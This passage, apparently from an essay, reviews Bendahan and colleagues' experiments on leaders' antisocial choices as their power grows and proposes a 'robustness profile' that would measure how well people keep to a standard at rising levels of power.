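The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the conditions of the study. If a thousand employees all returned wallets containing $94, we could conclude that employees rarely keep such wallets, but we couldn't put any limit on how often they would steal from a national treasury. To infer anything about the treasury, we would need a theory of how people's conduct changes as the stakes rise.

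Two measurements are not enough to show how the probability of an antisocial choice depends on a leader's number of followers. In the first of Bendahan and colleagues' experiments, going from one follower to three raised that probability from 0.39 to 0.61. These results fit a curve that rises by the same amount each time the number of followers triples, which would reach 1 at about 21 followers. They fit equally well a curve that levels off at 0.7, in which case 30% of leaders would resist however many followers they had.

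Laboratory power is smaller than vast power, and it is also temporary. A leader in the experiment goes home after an hour or so to people who can still refuse her requests, whereas a ruler may spend decades among people who are afraid of her. In the second experiment, leaders who gained power behaved worse as the stages went on, but their power was also increasing, so we can't tell whether getting used to power would have been enough to make them worse. Participants also know that researchers will see at least the overall results and wouldn't let them do anything terrible.

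These differences could make people look better in the laboratory than they would be with vast power, because they still feel watched and the temptations are small. They could also make people look worse, because taking a few dollars from a stranger in a game seems trivial, and people who would happily do that might be horrified at the thought of taking his house. Random assignment makes Bendahan and colleagues' result convincing, but it also makes the experiment less like real life, where the people who gain power are not a random sample.

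### A robustness profile

A *profile* showing how people's conduct changes as their power increases would describe the robustness of their values better than any single number could. Let R(x) be the share of a stated group who meet a stated standard at power *x*. The profile lists R(x), with its margin of error, for every level of power tested, next to the same figures for a baseline group.

The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues already contains a small profile. Leaders meet the standard if they make no antisocial choice in the five decisions of a stage. The baseline is the group of leaders who had one follower and three options throughout. The figures are probabilities that the researchers estimated with a statistical model.

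| Stage and degree of power | Leaders who gained power | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: one follower, three options | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Stage 2: three followers, three options | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Stage 3: three followers, four options | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Vast power | Unknown | Unknown |

The baseline shows that conduct didn't get worse just because the game went on. It also suggests that the two groups may have differed slightly before either had extra power, so the fall from 0.40 to 0.22 is more informative than the 27-point gap in the last stage.

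A fuller profile would treat power as several quantities, since a person can gain one kind without the others. Researchers could separately vary how many people she affects, how much she stands to gain, whether anyone can find out what she did, whether anyone can retaliate, and how long her power lasts. They should follow the same people through every level, because an average rate of good behavior of 50 percent could mean that half of them always behave well or that everyone does so half the time. The first would help AI developers much more, since they could study the people who always behave well.

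The researchers should also publish their standard, or ideally more than one, before collecting the data. They could count the leaders who never take the antisocial option, and ask the followers whether they would want the same leader again. A leader who raised everyone's pay but made humiliating demands in return might do well by the first standard and badly by the second. Followers would have to answer when the leader had no way to punish or reward them for it.

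People who disagree about human values could use such profiles to argue about the same measurements. Someone who says that most people are decent could point to where R(x) is high, and a sceptic could point to where it begins to fall. Having an AI take part under the same rules would also make the comparison claim testable, although a game about money may be a poor test of an AI that has no use for it.

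The profile would still not cover anything close to vast power. A flat line up to the highest level tested would be mildly encouraging, but a value that depends on other people's ability to object could look robust until those people lost that ability. The profile would not show motives either, except where the researchers had managed to separate them. It would work best when nothing depended on the result. If a government used it to decide whom to trust with more power, the people who most wanted that power would have the strongest reason to behave well until they had it.
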